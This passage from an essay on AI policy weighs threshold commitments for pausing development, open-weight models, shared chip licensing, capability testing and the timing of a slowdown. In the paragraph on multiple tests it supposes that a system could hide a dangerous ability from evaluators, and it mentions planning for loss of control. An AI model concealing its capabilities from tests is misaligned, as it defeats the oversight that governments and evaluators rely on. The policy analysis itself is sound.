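Recent history gives some support to Narayanan's worry that governments would lose legitimacy. In his discussion with Cotra, he pointed to SB 1047, a proposed California AI law. He considered it relatively weak, yet powerful companies opposed it alongside scholars who objected on principle to government overreach. He expects stronger measures to meet proportionally stronger opposition.

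A threshold commitment partly addresses his objection, since it restricts nobody until a system reaches the stated level. He also gave an example of a measure that might persuade him. If better AI shifted the balance in computer security towards attackers, there might be a level of capability at which to "apply the brakes". A legislature could write such a measure into law.

But the margin formula weakens this answer. A government that needs a year to respond has to act when the balance has barely begun to shift and critics can still fairly call the danger speculative. Waiting for more convincing evidence leaves it less time to respond. Only shorter response times would ease this conflict without lowering the standard of evidence.

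A pause would also do little to keep an ability from attackers if they could download a model that had it. Open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier, so they would catch up during a six-month pause at the leading companies unless open developers stopped too. Cotra asked whether governments should create the power to restrict open models before they need it. She was torn because those models also let outsiders see what AI can do. Narayanan saw some value in having the power but doubted that future risks justified restricting open models now.

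Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed powers to slow every company except one it favours. A published level and an independent tester would make that harder, though officials could still choose a level that only one company had reached. Aguirre's chip licences could require signatures from several authorities. If any three of five were enough, no single authority could shut down a company or exempt it.

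Relying on a single trigger has the flaw that Narayanan sees in safeguards that fail all at once. If the test misses the capability, there may be no later point at which anyone has agreed to act. If three tests each caught a dangerous system 80% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time. But the errors might not be independent, since a system that could hide its ability from one test could probably hide it from the others.

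Governments therefore need plans for dangers that no test detects. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans for loss of control, severe job losses and international instability, as well as war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. They also suggest working out with data-centre operators how to pause specific AI research without switching off everything else. Rehearsals can expose ordinary failures. Services Australia, for example, might have learned from a single practice message how slowly it read the inbox that OpenAI used to report the Medicare breach.

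### Slowing now or preparing to slow later

A later pause would have the advantage of better evidence, and researchers could use stronger AI systems to help make the next ones safe. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* stresses that this work would still take time, even if AI did most of it. A pause would provide that time only if people knew how to impose and verify it.

Christiano's proposed slowdown would allow more time for those preparations, which for him include security, governance and risk management. Suppose the danger is 12 months away at the current pace and the preparations take 18 months. If the pace were halved for the first year, that year would bring only six months' worth of progress. The remaining progress would take another six months at full speed, so the preparations would be finished just in time. If the danger were three years away, the same slowdown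 would be unnecessary for that purpose and would delay useful technology.

The disagreement is therefore largely about dates. Christiano sees meaningful risk within six to twelve months, and anyone who shares that view can't wait for an 18-month programme. Someone who expects full automation around 2040, as Erdil does, can reasonably build the tools first. Preparing too early would be the smaller mistake, though. It would waste some money on verification tools and emergency plans, whereas a government without them might be unable to stop anything if the danger came early.

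Building the tools is a sensible first step on either forecast, and it doesn't require rival companies to slow down. But it could become an excuse to delay a slowdown indefinitely. A government could guard against that with one more threshold commitment: if AI systems reach a stated level before the tools are ready, companies must slow down until they are.
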